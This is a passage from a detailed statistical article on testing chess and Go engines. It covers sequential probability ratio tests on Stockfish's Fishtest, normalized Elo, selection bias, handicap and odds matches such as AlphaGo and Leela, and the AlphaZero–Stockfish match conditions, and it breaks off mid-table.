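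The limit of 19 keeps the probability of accepting H1 when H0 is true to at most 1/19, or about 5%, however often the tester checks the results. Every sequence of results that ends with H1 accepted is at least 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0, so the total probability of accepting H1 is also at least 19 times as high under H1. That total can't exceed 100% under H1, so it can't exceed 1/19 under H0.

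Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving the (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's test needs the fewest games on average for its error rates, but only with exact limits, which have no simple formula. The usual limits are approximate because the LLR tends to jump slightly past them. For strong chess engines, this jump is usually negligible because a single game pair typically moves the LLR by about 0.01.

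### The calculation for game pairs

For paired games, developers can treat the average result of a pair as a draw from a bell curve with variance σ². For one pair with result xᵢ, the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves is:

((xᵢ − s₀)² − (xᵢ − s₁)²)/(2σ²) = (s₁ − s₀)(2xᵢ − s₀ − s₁)/(2σ²)

Adding this up over N pairs with mean x gives:

LLR ≈ N(s₁ − s₀)(2x − s₀ − s₁)/(2σ²)

The LLR rises as long as the new version scores above the midpoint between the two hypotheses. The tester has to estimate σ² from the results. A test that replaces unknown quantities with their best-fitting values under each hypothesis is called a *generalized* SPRT. According to Stockfish's documentation, this test behaves like Wald's original when the chosen error rates are very small.

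The 4,186-game example from the section on paired games has 2,093 pairs, a mean of 0.51995 and a pair variance of 0.06437. With hypotheses of 0 and 5 Elo, s₀ is 0.5 and s₁ is 0.50720:

LLR ≈ 2,093 · 0.00720 · (1.03990 − 1.00720)/(2 · 0.06437) ≈ 3.8

This is above 2.94, so the new version passes. A real test with these hypotheses and limits would have stopped as soon as the value crossed a limit, after about 3,200 games if the lead had grown steadily. In the forum thread *sprt tourney manager*, Michel Van den Bergh gives an alternative formula that treats the variance as unknown from the start. It also yields 3.8 here.

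*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the guide this example comes from, lists an LLR of only 2.90, with limits of −2.25 and 2.89 for a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% chance of missing a real gain. The LLR is lower almost certainly because the "5" in the hypothesis is in normalized Elo rather than ordinary Elo. With that reading, the formula gives 2.9, so the test did stop when the LLR first crossed the upper limit.

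The guide also says that a lead is sound if it is larger than its error margin, and that testers should continue the match if it is smaller. Using this advice as a stopping rule would mean running the same repeated 5% test, so the decision to stop should depend only on the LLR.

### Normalized Elo

*Normalized Elo* converts the ratio δ/σ from the sample-size formula (the lead in score divided by the standard deviation of a single game) to a scale that resembles ordinary Elo:

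normalized Elo = 347.4 · (s − ½)/σ

Here σ² is the variance per game after pairing, which is twice the pair variance. The factor 347.4 makes the two kinds of Elo agree for nearly equal programs that never draw. Draws and pairing make σ smaller, so the normalized figure is farther from zero. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists a May 2026 test result of −1.50 Elo, which is −2.95 normalized Elo.

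If e is the observed normalized Elo after n games, and e₀ and e₁ are the two hypotheses, the formula for the LLR becomes:

LLR ≈ n(e₁ − e₀)(2e − e₀ − e₁)/(2 · 347.4²)

The variance no longer appears, which is why the draw rate and the openings don't affect the expected length of a test.

Normalized Elo is less suitable for rating lists because its differences don't always add up. Laskos had engines of very different strength play 7,000 games per pairing and calculated (s − ½)/σ for each pairing. Three matches linking the strongest engine to a much weaker one through two intermediate engines gave 0.55, 1.85 and 1.76, a total of about 4.2, but a direct match between the strongest engine and the weaker one gave 10.1. For engines only about 50 Elo apart, the values added up roughly as they should.

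### How Fishtest decides on a change

Fishtest runs on computers that volunteers lend to the Stockfish project, which by 2023 could draw on tens of thousands of processor cores. Each computer compiles the two versions, plays games between them and reports the results every eight games. The server combines the results, updates the LLR and ends the test when the LLR reaches a limit. It also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

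Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a change to pass first with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then with 60 seconds plus 0.6. A change that passes both stages still needs a maintainer's approval. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses.

| Type of change | H0 → H1, short games | H0 → H1, long games |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to gain strength | 0 → 2 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
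| Meant to simplify the code | −1.75 → 0.25 | −1.75 → 0.25 |

The figures are in normalized Elo. Developers of weaker engines, who can still find large gains, often use 0 and 10 instead. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the hypotheses, so this test needs only about a twenty-fifth as many games as one with 0 and 2.

The short games eliminate most bad changes, and each takes about a sixth as long as a long game. The long games help eliminate changes that work only at high speed. One change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) passed the short test after 134,144 games but failed the long one after 75,360, with 96 more losses than wins. Either it helped only in fast games or it passed the short test by luck.

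Michael Chaly's September 2025 change to Stockfish passed both tests. Stockfish sometimes searches a little further just before the final stage of its search, and Chaly restricted this extra search to positions where the engine had already stored a deep enough analysis. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1856* (2025) gives the counts.

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 35,872 | 107,754 |
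| Wins–draws–losses | 9,548–17,088–9,236 | 27,784–52,646–27,324 |
| Pairs with 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points | 101, 4,075, 9,295, 4,341, 124 | 47, 11,528, 30,300, 11,922, 80 |
| Observed lead, ordinary Elo | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Observed lead, normalized Elo | 5.93 | 3.15 |
| LLR at the end | 2.93 | 2.94 |

For the long games, the formula gives 107,754 · 2 · (6.29 − 3.0)/(2 · 347.4²), or 2.94, which matches the listed value. The short test ended just below 2.94, probably because the software allows for the expected jump past the limit. Chaly's small restriction took 143,626 games to approve.

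### How long a test takes

Nobody can know in advance how many games a sequential test will take, but the average number is easy to calculate if the LLR behaves like a random walk. The table assumes that a change has the same normalized Elo value in short and long games.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Passes the short test | Average games in the short test | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01% | 59,000 | almost never |
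| 0 | 5% | 160,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 260,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88,000 | 99% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 44,000 | over 99.9% |

A fixed-length match would need about 327,000 games for the same error rates. The SPRT takes half as many on average if either hypothesis is exactly true, and fewer if the change is clearly good or bad.

The test takes longest on average when the true gain lies halfway between the hypotheses, which is also where the verdict matters least. Length varies a lot between individual tests. At the halfway point, its standard deviation is over 200,000 games, so some tests run to half a million or more.

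The number of games in real tests varies over a similar range. A change that made Stockfish about 5% faster passed its short test after 23,168 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113* (2025). In August 2026, Guy Vreuls submitted a change that helps Stockfish find checkmates, and the developers only wanted to check that it did no harm elsewhere. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) lists 203,424 short games and 253,488 long ones for this change. The new version lost 16 more of the long games than it won and still passed, because an even result is closer to 0.25 than to −1.75.

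The LLR in Vreuls's short test ended at 3.37, well past the limit of 2.94, probably because many computers were still playing when it reached the limit and their results arrived afterwards.

A simplification with no effect on strength has about a 90% chance of passing each stage, so roughly one in five fails at least once. Stockfish's developers accept these failures in order to reject harmful simplifications. Tests of neutral simplifications are usually long, averaging about 190,000 games per stage, but luck can shorten them considerably. The simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) needed 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones.

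A tester with one computer can set a maximum number of games. If the LLR is still between the limits when the match reaches that maximum, the tester should report the result as inconclusive instead of declaring the current leader the winner.

### Why the observed lead is too large

A test that passes tends to stop during a lucky stretch, so the lead at that moment overstates the true gain. The size of the problem follows from the formula for the LLR. Setting it to 2.94 and solving for the observed lead gives:

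observed normalized Elo ≈ (e₀ + e₁)/2 + 177,700/n

This formula applies when the two hypotheses are 2 apart, as on Fishtest. For Chaly's long test, it gives 1.5 + 177,700/107,754, or 3.15, which equals the observed lead. The observed lead adds no information once readers know that a test passed and how many games it took.

The formula also implies that any change, even a worthless one, must show an observed lead of at least 1 to pass the short test. If the random-walk model holds, a change worth 2 normalized Elo shows an average lead of about 2.7 when it passes. A worthless change that passes by luck shows the same average lead after the same average number of games, so a tester can't tell the two apart by the size of the lead.

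Stopping a match early also makes a result look more significant than it is. The Stockfish network from November 2025 led by 3.0 standard errors after 126,420 games. In a match of fixed length, a program no stronger than its opponent would do that well about once in 740 matches. But the network's result fits a test that can stop early, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, and a change that adds no strength has about a one in 84 chance (1.2%) of passing such a test at some point.

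Stockfish's developers correct the Elo estimates of finished tests by modelling the LLR as a random walk. But according to Stockfish's FAQ, the estimates are unbiased only for all tested changes taken together, including the failures. The accepted changes alone still look better than they are because they were selected for their good results, like the best of ten checkpoints.

Adding up the estimated gains from accepted changes therefore exaggerates progress. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish patches*, Blass complained that the published estimates for two months after Stockfish 10 implied more than 20 Elo per month, clearly more than direct matches against an older version showed, and blamed the developers for giving wrong information. The discrepancy is real, but selection alone would produce a discrepancy in this direction, even if the individual tests contained no errors.

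### Worthless changes among the accepted ones

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a passed test makes it "reasonably certain" that a change gains more than 0 Elo. That depends on how many of the tested changes improve the program. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 950 have no effect and 50 are worth 2 normalized Elo. About 48 of the changes with no effect will pass the short test, and so will about 48 of the good ones. Half of the changes that pass then have no effect, even though every test had a false-positive rate of 5%.

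The second stage removes nearly all the worthless changes that pass the first. On average, fewer than one of the 950 passes both tests, compared with about 39 of the 50 good changes. The improvement comes partly from the fresh games and partly from the stricter hypotheses in the long test.

Developers can undo some of this protection by testing several variants of the same idea. If someone tests five variants of a worthless idea, the chance that at least one passes the short test is 23%. Stockfish therefore limits developers to four or five tries per idea. They may also combine failed changes that came close and test them together, but only two at a time and only if both are trivial. They may not stop a standard test early, except to fix a critical bug soon after it starts.

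The two-stage test is weaker at screening out harmful simplifications. A simplification that weakens the program by 0.75 normalized Elo, halfway between the hypotheses, passes each stage half the time and both stages a quarter of the time. In Stockfish's long games this is a loss of only about 0.35 ordinary Elo, but such losses add up.

Matches against an old release can reveal whether this is happening, because they measure the combined effect of all the changes since then. These *regression tests* have a fixed number of games, so early stopping doesn't bias them, but they can't identify which change was harmful. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the difference between two such results has an error of 2 to 3 Elo, more than most single changes are worth. The developers run the tests mainly to track progress, since they consider harmful changes very unlikely to get through. Stockfish 19's gain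 of up to 44 Elo over version 18 is evidence that the accepted changes helped overall, but the gain would be about the same if a few of them were worthless.

### Bernstein races

Unlike the SPRT, a *Bernstein race* doesn't require the tester to name a difference worth detecting. Cauwet and Teytaud used this method to tune strategies for card and board games. After each game, the tester calculates a confidence interval for the win rate, widened to account for these repeated checks, and stops when the interval no longer contains 50%. The chance of choosing the weaker program is at most the chosen error rate, whatever the two programs' strengths.

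If two programs are exactly equal, a race with an error rate of 5% has a 95% chance of never ending. Cauwet and Teytaud therefore used a *limited race*, which also stops once the win rate is known to within 0.01 and then picks the current leader. The guarantee no longer holds in that case, but the loss from a wrong choice is small.

A limited race suits problems where large gains are still available. In Batawaf, a relative of the card game War, players decide only the order in which they return won cards to their deck. Returning the best card first won 68.8% of 10,000 games against a random order. A race would detect an advantage like that quickly. A limited race with a precision of 0.01 in win rate would be useless for Stockfish, because that difference is worth about 7 Elo without draws, several times the gain from a typical accepted change.

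## Handicaps as a way to measure large differences

A sequential test can quickly show that one program is much stronger than another, but not how much stronger. If the better program wins nearly every game, even a long match leaves the gap uncertain. Testers can instead give the weaker program a head start, or *handicap*, and look for the handicap that makes the match even.

### Why lopsided scores are imprecise

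At a score of s, the Elo curve has a slope of 174/(s(1 − s)), where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Without draws, the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n). Multiplying the two gives:

standard error in Elo ≈ 174/√(n · s(1 − s))

The score itself becomes less noisy as it approaches 100%, but the curve steepens faster than the noise shrinks.

| True score | Elo difference | Games for a standard error of 20 Elo | Expected losses in those games |
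|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 300 | 150 |
| 75% | 191 | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 382 | 840 | 84 |
| 99% | 798 | 7,600 | 76 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 76,000 | 76 |

A 99% score needs about 25 times as many games as a 50% score for the same precision. At very high scores, the standard error is roughly 174 divided by the square root of the number of losses, so a match with hardly any losses contains hardly any information about the size of the gap. (With only a few losses the formula itself is rough, and an exact interval is better.)

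A handicap that brings the score near 50% reduces the number of games needed from 7,600 back to 300. But the match then measures the gap between one program and another with a head start. To work out the gap in even games, the tester has to know how large an advantage the head start gives.

### Handicap stones and komi

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

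In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones already on the board. Each stone is in effect a free move. Human players traditionally give one stone per rank of difference. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning an even game.

Human players usually drop komi in handicap games, which slightly increases Black's advantage. Moving first without komi is worth about half a move, so a standard handicap of K stones is worth K − ½ free moves. Silver and colleagues kept the komi of 7.5 points because they had trained AlphaGo's value network only for that komi. With komi, K stones are worth K − 1 free moves, so their four-stone handicap was worth three free moves instead of the usual three and a half.

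Changing the komi also lets a tester adjust the handicap by a fraction of a stone. If 7.5 points offset half a move, a whole move is worth about 15 points. With *reverse komi*, Black receives the points.

### AlphaGo's games with four stones

AlphaGo lost only one of its 495 even games against other programs, to Zen. Silver and colleagues then had AlphaGo give three of those programs a four-stone handicap. They list win rates and 95% intervals but not the number of games, which readers can estimate from the width of each interval. The paper labels its intervals Agresti–Coull, but they fit the Wilson formula, so the fourth column uses that formula to estimate the number of games.

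| Opponent | AlphaGo's win rate, even games | Win rate giving four stones | Handicap games, estimated | Lead despite the stones, in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 100% (97% to 100%) | 77% (69% to 84%) | about 120 | 210 (140 to 290) |
| Zen | 99% (93% to 100%) | 86% (77% to 92%) | about 85 | 315 (210 to 425) |
| Pachi | 100% (98% to 100%) | 99% (97% to 100%) | 175 to 500 | 800 (at least 600) |

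The even games against Crazy Stone show only that AlphaGo was at least 600 Elo stronger. With a four-stone handicap, the interval for AlphaGo's remaining lead is just 150 Elo wide. Against Pachi, four stones were far too few, so the handicap games are almost as uninformative as the even games.

AlphaGo won more than half its handicap games against all three, so the fair handicap against each was above four stones. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, writes that this version of AlphaGo could give Zen or Crazy Stone four stones, that the version that played Lee Sedol could give this version three, and that a newer version, AlphaGo Master, could give the Lee Sedol version three. Being able to give four stones evidently meant still winning most games, rather than breaking even.

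Nobody has shown that handicaps add up, so these results do not establish a ten-stone gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Master. David Silver warned at the summit that the stones may not convert directly to human handicaps. Professional players suggested that this may be because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead, so a version that receives three stones may give back some of the advantage.

### Chess without a knight, rook or queen

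The chess equivalent is *piece odds*, where the stronger side starts with a piece missing. Volunteers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to start without a knight, a rook or even the queen against human opponents. By December 2025, these versions had played over a million games on the website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Their matches against strong players consist of far fewer games.

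*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, describes a ten-game result in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) and the matches against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The last row comes from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

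| Leela plays without | Opponent | Minutes + seconds per move | Games | Leela's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 + 10 | 18 | 83% | 68% to 99% |
| Knight | Anonymous grandmaster, 2024 | 20 + 5 | 10 | 55% | 27% to 80% |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 16 | 88% | 64% to 97% |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 + 2 | 14 | 68% | 49% to 87% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | mostly 3 + 2 | 59 | 75% | 66% to 85% |
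| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, 2025 | 90 + 30 | 31 | 71% | 58% to 84% |
| Queen, opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 + 1 | 34 | 41% | 26% to 58% |

The intervals for the anonymous grandmaster, Nakamura's knight-odds match and Xiong assume no draws, so they may be too wide. The games against the top 50 probably include Nakamura's 14 at rook odds. Nakamura also drew a match against the queen-odds version at bullet speed, where each player has only a minute or two per game.

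These samples are enough to establish large changes. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, scored 33% against grandmasters at knight odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Leela's 83% against Lenderman is about 400 Elo better, with a margin of error of roughly 230, although the opponents were different.

These matches are too small for finer comparisons. Kaufman took Nakamura's two blitz matches as a sign that the difference between a rook handicap and a knight handicap is smaller than many had thought. Leela scored 20 points lower without the rook than without the knight, but the margin of error on that difference is about 25 points, so the two handicaps could be equal or very different. Kaufman had also upgraded the hardware between the matches.

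Xiong's 20–14 score has a different problem, which is that it was the best of many attempts. He won a $300 prize offered to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Many masters tried, and they could keep playing until they had a good run. Even a player exactly equal to the bot would do at least as well as Xiong about one time in five if there were no draws. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

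### Time odds

A tester can also leave the starting position unchanged and give the stronger program less time. With these *time odds*, both programs still play the kind of positions they were built for, and the tester can adjust the handicap in steps as small as needed.

The main drawback is that a large gap requires an extreme ratio of thinking times. In the Komodo match from the first section, doubling the thinking time added 51 Elo at the slowest speed. At that rate, offsetting a gap of 400 Elo would take a ratio of about 230 to 1, so a program that normally thinks for ten seconds would have to move in about 0.04 seconds.

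Doubling the thinking time usually adds more Elo when the starting time is short. Silver and colleagues measured a similar effect by running AlphaGo at two seconds per move on different hardware, which also changes the amount of search. Going from one search thread to two added 190 Elo, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. Going from one graphics processor to two added 557 Elo, while going from four to eight added only 40. The value of a time handicap therefore has to be measured at the speeds being used.

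When a program gives piece odds to a person, changing the time control is often the easiest way to adjust the handicap. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than it helps the side giving the odds. Any player who can beat the bot at knight odds in slow games therefore has a "fair time control", a speed at which the match would be even.

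The 2026 challenge at queen-for-knight odds fits this. Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes per player and no extra time per move, or similar limits. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and Leela's performance fell by over 100 Elo. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move adds over a minute to a player's three minutes. Part of the drop may be due to opponents' practice, because most of the slower games came later.

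One month of knight-odds games seems to contradict the pattern. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler lists scores of 92.5% in 511 bullet games, 91.7% in 551 blitz games and 93.4% in 61 rapid games, which are slower. But the players chose their own time limits, so the rapid games may have attracted weaker players. A fair test would have the same people play at each speed.

### A handicap has no fixed Elo value

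The Elo value of a four-stone handicap seems to vary between programs, so testers probably can't add a fixed number to the score from handicap games. In Silver and colleagues' ratings, four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 Elo, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, so the two stronger programs gained more from the same head start.

The ratings depend on a model that combines many pairings, and the model fits the handicap games poorly. It predicts that AlphaGo would win 89% of its games when giving Crazy Stone four stones, above the 69% to 84% interval from the actual games. It is safer to compare the same two programs with and without the stones. This works for weakened versions of AlphaGo because their scores were far enough from 0% and 100%.

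| AlphaGo version | Opponent | Win rate, even games | Win rate giving four stones | Value of the stones, in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neural networks, no random playouts | Crazy Stone | 74% | 12% | 530 ± 105 |
| Random playouts, no neural networks | Pachi | 78% | 32% | 350 ± 65 |
| Policy network alone, no search | Pachi | 55% | 35% | 140 ± 100 |

The last two rows have the same opponent and the same four stones, but the value of the handicap differs by about 210 Elo, more than chance can easily explain. So the value depends on both the program that gives the handicap and the one that receives it. One possible reason for the difference is that the policy network, which proposes moves, had learned from human games, 35% of which were handicap games. It also played without search, so it may have been a different kind of opponent.

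Piece odds have the same problem. The Leela Chess Zero project compares *performance ratings*, which are the opponents' average rating plus the Elo difference that corresponds to the score. Playing without a rook, its bot had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against the top 50 and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The project attributes the gap of about 600 Elo to people playing much better with more time.

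That is probably part of it, but the blitz opponents were also rated 548 points higher on average, and the bot's performance tends to rise with its opponents' rating. It performed at 2417 against titled players in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero explains that the bot plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. Separating the two causes would require games in which the same people play at both speeds.

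### Playing from behind

Most programs learn from even games and choose moves that would work against an equally strong opponent. When a program starts without its queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little basis for choosing between them. It may trade pieces and leave its opponent an easy win, while a person would try to keep the game complicated. The result of a handicap match therefore reflects this weakness as well as the program's strength.

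*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, and Joshi varied how many positions Leela searched per move.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, standard search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, searching more eventually made the results worse. The deeper the engine searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent, so it avoids traps that a weaker opponent would have fallen into. Joshi lists no game counts with these figures, and with 100 games per setting the fall from 35% to 25% could be luck. The gap between the methods at 20,000 positions is much too large to be luck.

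Joshi's method, *search-contempt*, changes only the part of the search that predicts the opponent's replies:

1. For each position where the opponent is to move, the engine searches normally up to a set number of visits.
2. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
3. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, while it continues to search its own moves normally.

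The imagined opponent therefore keeps making plausible mistakes, however long the engine searches. With a search of 20,000 positions, the change adds about 450 Elo against this opponent. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo against people online.

According to Marcogio9, Leela's developers also fine-tuned the network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. In the thread on Nakamura's matches, one forum member suspected that the resulting style works against people but less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that the odds versions are also much better than normal engines at giving odds to bots trained on human games, and probably somewhat better against traditional engines.

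In KataGo's original training, Black received up to three free moves in 5% of games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). In 90% of those, the program adjusted komi to make the game fair again, so only about 0.5% of all games had an uncompensated handicap.

KataGo also cares about points, which helps when winning looks hopeless. It adds this term to the usual value of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

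c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of its search, b is the width of the board, and c is a weight that Wu set to 0.5 and later to 0.4. On a full-size board with c = 0.4, finishing 10 points better than predicted adds about 0.12, as much as a 6-percentage-point rise in the probability of winning. A program that predicts a 40-point loss therefore still rates a 30-point loss higher, and it may catch up if its opponent keeps making small mistakes.

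In some games of a later KataGo training run, one side had more search than the other but started at a disadvantage. An extra input told the network which side it was on. In the forum thread *KataGo new run*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, explains that the stronger side learned to make the game messy and the weaker side learned to keep it simple. In games with many handicap stones, the new version no longer began by invading all four corners. Forum members were impressed, but the thread contains example games rather than match results, so it doesn't show how many extra stones the training is worth.

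### Finding the 50% handicap

A handicap has no fixed Elo value, so the most reliable way to summarize a large difference in strength is to report the handicap itself. A tester plays a batch of games at each of several handicaps, lists each handicap's results in a separate table row, and estimates the handicap at which the score would be 50%.

In this invented example, Go program A gives program B different numbers of stones and plays 200 games at each handicap. White receives a komi of 7.5 in the even games and none in the others.

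| Stones given by A | Games | A's wins | A's score | 95% interval (Wilson) | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 198 | 99% | 96% to 99.7% | 798 (573 to 1,024) |
| 2 | 200 | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% | 263 (201 to 326) |
| 3 | 200 | 128 | 64% | 57% to 70% | 100 (50 to 150) |
| 4 | 200 | 84 | 42% | 35% to 49% | −56 (−105 to −7) |

The score passes 50% between three and four stones. If the Elo difference falls in a straight line between those two rows, it reaches zero at:

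3 + 100/(100 + 56) ≈ 3.64 stones

Each of the two rows has a standard error of about 25 Elo, so the 95% interval for the fair handicap from these 400 handicap games is roughly 3.4 to 3.9 stones. The even games, by contrast, leave an interval 450 Elo wide.

Interpolation is much safer than extrapolation. With only the first two rows, the tester would have to guess how the value of a stone changes beyond two stones. The tester should also check the estimate with new games. At about 15 points per stone, a handicap of four stones with a komi of 5.5 for White is close to 3.64 stones. If A scores near 50% under those conditions, the estimate holds.

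Chess handicaps come in coarser steps, and strong human opponents are scarce. The Leela Chess Zero project therefore keeps the handicap fixed and estimates the rating of a player who would score 50% against the engine. For slow games, the estimates are about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds estimate is a reasonable reading of 31 games, but the knight-odds estimate is mostly a judgment from other evidence, because the event included only two games at those odds. Leela won both, and the project's post describes the win against the stronger player as one that "confirms" the estimate, but one game is far too little evidence for that.

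Anyone reporting such an estimate also has to name the rating list, because the same queen-for-knight games gave a performance rating of 2582 on FIDE's blitz list, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

A single total score is misleading if the handicap changes during the match. In the match announced for December 2024, grandmaster Awonder Liang could request a new time limit after every two games, depending on the results. This is a sensible way to find a fair contest, but it pushes the total towards 50% whatever the players' strength. The useful result is the score at each time limit, along with the number of games played at that limit.

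## Reporting results across rules, time limits and hardware

A win rate depends on the *setting* of the match: the rules, starting positions, time or search limit, hardware, and treatment of illegal moves and crashes. The same two programs can get a very different result in another setting. The best-known dispute about this followed the matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

### The 2017 match and the objections to it

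AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game chess match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Luck can't plausibly explain this result, because an equally strong program would win all 28 decisive games only about once in 270 million matches. Critics argued that the match conditions had held Stockfish back.

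Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted on the Lichess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not benefit from its developers' extensive work on making it spend extra time at critical moments. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes another critic, Collados, who found the choice odd because most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

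According to chess24, critics also complained that Stockfish had an unusual number of processor cores and too little memory for storing the positions it had analysed. Stockfish 8 was about a year old, and AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

### The 2018 matches

DeepMind published a new set of matches a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The table compares the main match from this set with the earlier match. The figure for Stockfish's memory in 2018 comes from the Chessprogramming wiki, and the intervals assume independent games.

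| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game + 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins–draws–losses | 28–72–0 | 155–839–6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Elo difference (95% interval) | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |

The new match changed the time limit, the number of cores and the memory, all of which critics had objected to. AlphaZero still won about 26 games for each one it lost. But its lead was about half as large as in the first match, so the critics may have been right that the first match made it look larger than it was.

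Further matches dealt with other doubts. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes the number of games from the paper's supplement.

| Objection or doubt | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 was out of date | 1,000 games against the development version of 13 January 2018 | AlphaZero won by a large margin |
| Stockfish needed a strong opening book | 1,000 games against a version with one | AlphaZero won by a large margin |
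| AlphaZero might depend on its favourite openings | 400 games from each of the most popular human openings | AlphaZero won from every opening |
| The same | 100 games from each of 50 openings from the 2016 engine championship | AlphaZero won convincingly |
| AlphaZero had better hardware | Matches in which AlphaZero had only a fraction of Stockfish's time | AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time |

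Chess for All Ages also quotes Matthew Lai of DeepMind, who said that critics could have found a bad line in any opening book and accused DeepMind of choosing the book because of it. DeepMind therefore picked a book generated by Stockfish. This is a good way to settle a disputed condition, because the losing side can hardly call its own program's recommendations unfair.

The results from set openings are more convincing combined than individually. The 2017 tests had 50 games for each opening and colour. ChessBase points out that AlphaZero lost 3–7, with 40 draws, in one line of the Sicilian Defence. An equal player would score that badly or worse in about 17% of such matches. There were 24 combinations of opening and colour, so a result like this is weak evidence that AlphaZero played the line badly.

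### What equal hardware would mean

The hardware objection is the hardest to settle, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network runs poorly without such chips. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of hardware it was designed for. They compare a first-generation TPU with a Titan V, a graphics card for ordinary computers, but warn that the designs are not directly comparable.

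Letting each program search the same number of positions would be an even worse standard. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so Stockfish would get a thousandth of AlphaZero's time. A limit on positions makes results easier to reproduce on another computer and works well for comparing two versions of the same engine, but a change that only makes an engine faster would show no gain.

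The matches with unequal time let readers compare the programs without deciding what counts as equal hardware. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish won only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. A reader who thinks AlphaZero's four TPUs were five times as powerful as Stockfish's 44 processor cores can therefore still conclude that AlphaZero was stronger, but a reader who thinks they were 30 times as powerful can't.

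None of this tells us how AlphaZero would do against a current version of Stockfish, which now uses a neural network too.

### The same program under different rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained a separate AlphaZero for standard chess and for each of nine variants. Each program then played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The table shows White's score in standard chess and six of the variants.

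| Variant | Changed rule | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | none | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Torpedo | pawns may always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may also move two squares from their third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| No castling | castling is illegal | 53.3% | 51.3% |
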